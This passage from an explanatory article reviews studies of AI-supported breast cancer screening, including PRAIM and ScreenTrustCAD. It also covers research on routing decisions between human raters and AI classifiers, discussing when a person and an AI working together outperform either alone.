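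This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can find more cancers than radiologists without it, with fewer readings. It doesn't show what deferral alone contributes, because at least one radiologist read every examination and saw the AI's score. The gain could have come from the AI's marks, from knowing its score, or from concentrating second readings on the riskiest examinations. The trial had no group in which the AI alone assessed the mammograms, so it can't show whether the team beat the AI.

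#### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger but non-randomised study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read each examination, and each chose whether to use viewing software with AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it.

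The software marked an examination "normal" in the worklist if the AI rated it very unlikely to show cancer. For examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged such an examination unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert that showed the location of the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. A missing "normal" label resembled a deferral notice, but radiologists couldn't tell from it whether the AI's rating was uncertain or highly suspicious.

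After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. It recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). The size of the gain depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it. Radiologists had used the AI software more often for examinations it labelled "normal", which made the two groups hard to compare directly. The result held under several other methods of adjustment, but only randomisation could rule out every difference between the groups.

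The alerts are the clearest clue to where the gain came from. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. This is the reverse of deferral, because the AI corrected radiologists after they had made their own judgement.

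The "normal" labels mainly saved time. The median reading took 16 seconds for examinations with the label and 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 examinations with this label in the AI group would have gone undetected at screening. The calculation is another replay, so it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before.

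#### A study with AI as a separate reader

PRAIM didn't test the AI alone either. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, came closer to the full comparison. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and that examinations with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference. According to the ten-year review, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more). The AI as the only initial reader found 2% fewer than two radiologists (7% fewer to 4% more).

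The combination found the most cancers of the three, but its lead over two radiologists was small, and these figures don't include a direct test of its lead over the AI. When AI was the only initial reader, radiologists still settled the suspicious cases. If one reader's suspicion is enough to trigger further review, adding a reader also tends to increase both the cancers found and the false alarms, so the number of cancers found isn't enough to show which arrangement is most accurate.

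Systems that use AI to decide which examinations need more attention do better on false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies of such systems and found about the same detection rate as with standard reading (2% higher, interval 2% lower to 7% higher) and 11% fewer recalls. For a screening programme short of radiologists, that can be a good reason to adopt AI even if the team is no better at finding cancer than the AI alone.

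### What better classifiers leave for people to add

One reason for pessimism is that routing can't improve a classifier's accuracy by more than its error rate. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their routing tests because the model was already right on 98.3% of them. The raters were right on 81.7%, and even a person who knew every answer the model missed could have added only 1.7 points. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so people can probably add even less on many of these tasks now. A person who sees and can overrule every answer may introduce more errors than they correct, as happened in most of the older experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

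The optimistic view is that researchers have measured a real opportunity for people and models to do better together, but have so far used crude methods to capture it. Shi and colleagues found that, on held-out questions, people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped with each other. Perfect routing between people and either model would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% between the two models. People therefore offered something that a second model didn't, even though these raters weren't specialists and some of their correct answers must have been guesses.

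Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement before showing any advice. The PRAIM alerts followed the second approach, and radiologists rejected about half of them, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. Better routing would also require learning where the person is right, which takes records of the person's and the classifier's answers on the same cases. Those records would need regular updating, because a new classifier may correct the errors that people used to catch.

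Most of the experiments also gave people and the classifier the same photograph or text, which left out the clearest source of complementarity: information that only the person has. But a hospital can often give the classifier the same records as clinicians, so that advantage may not last.
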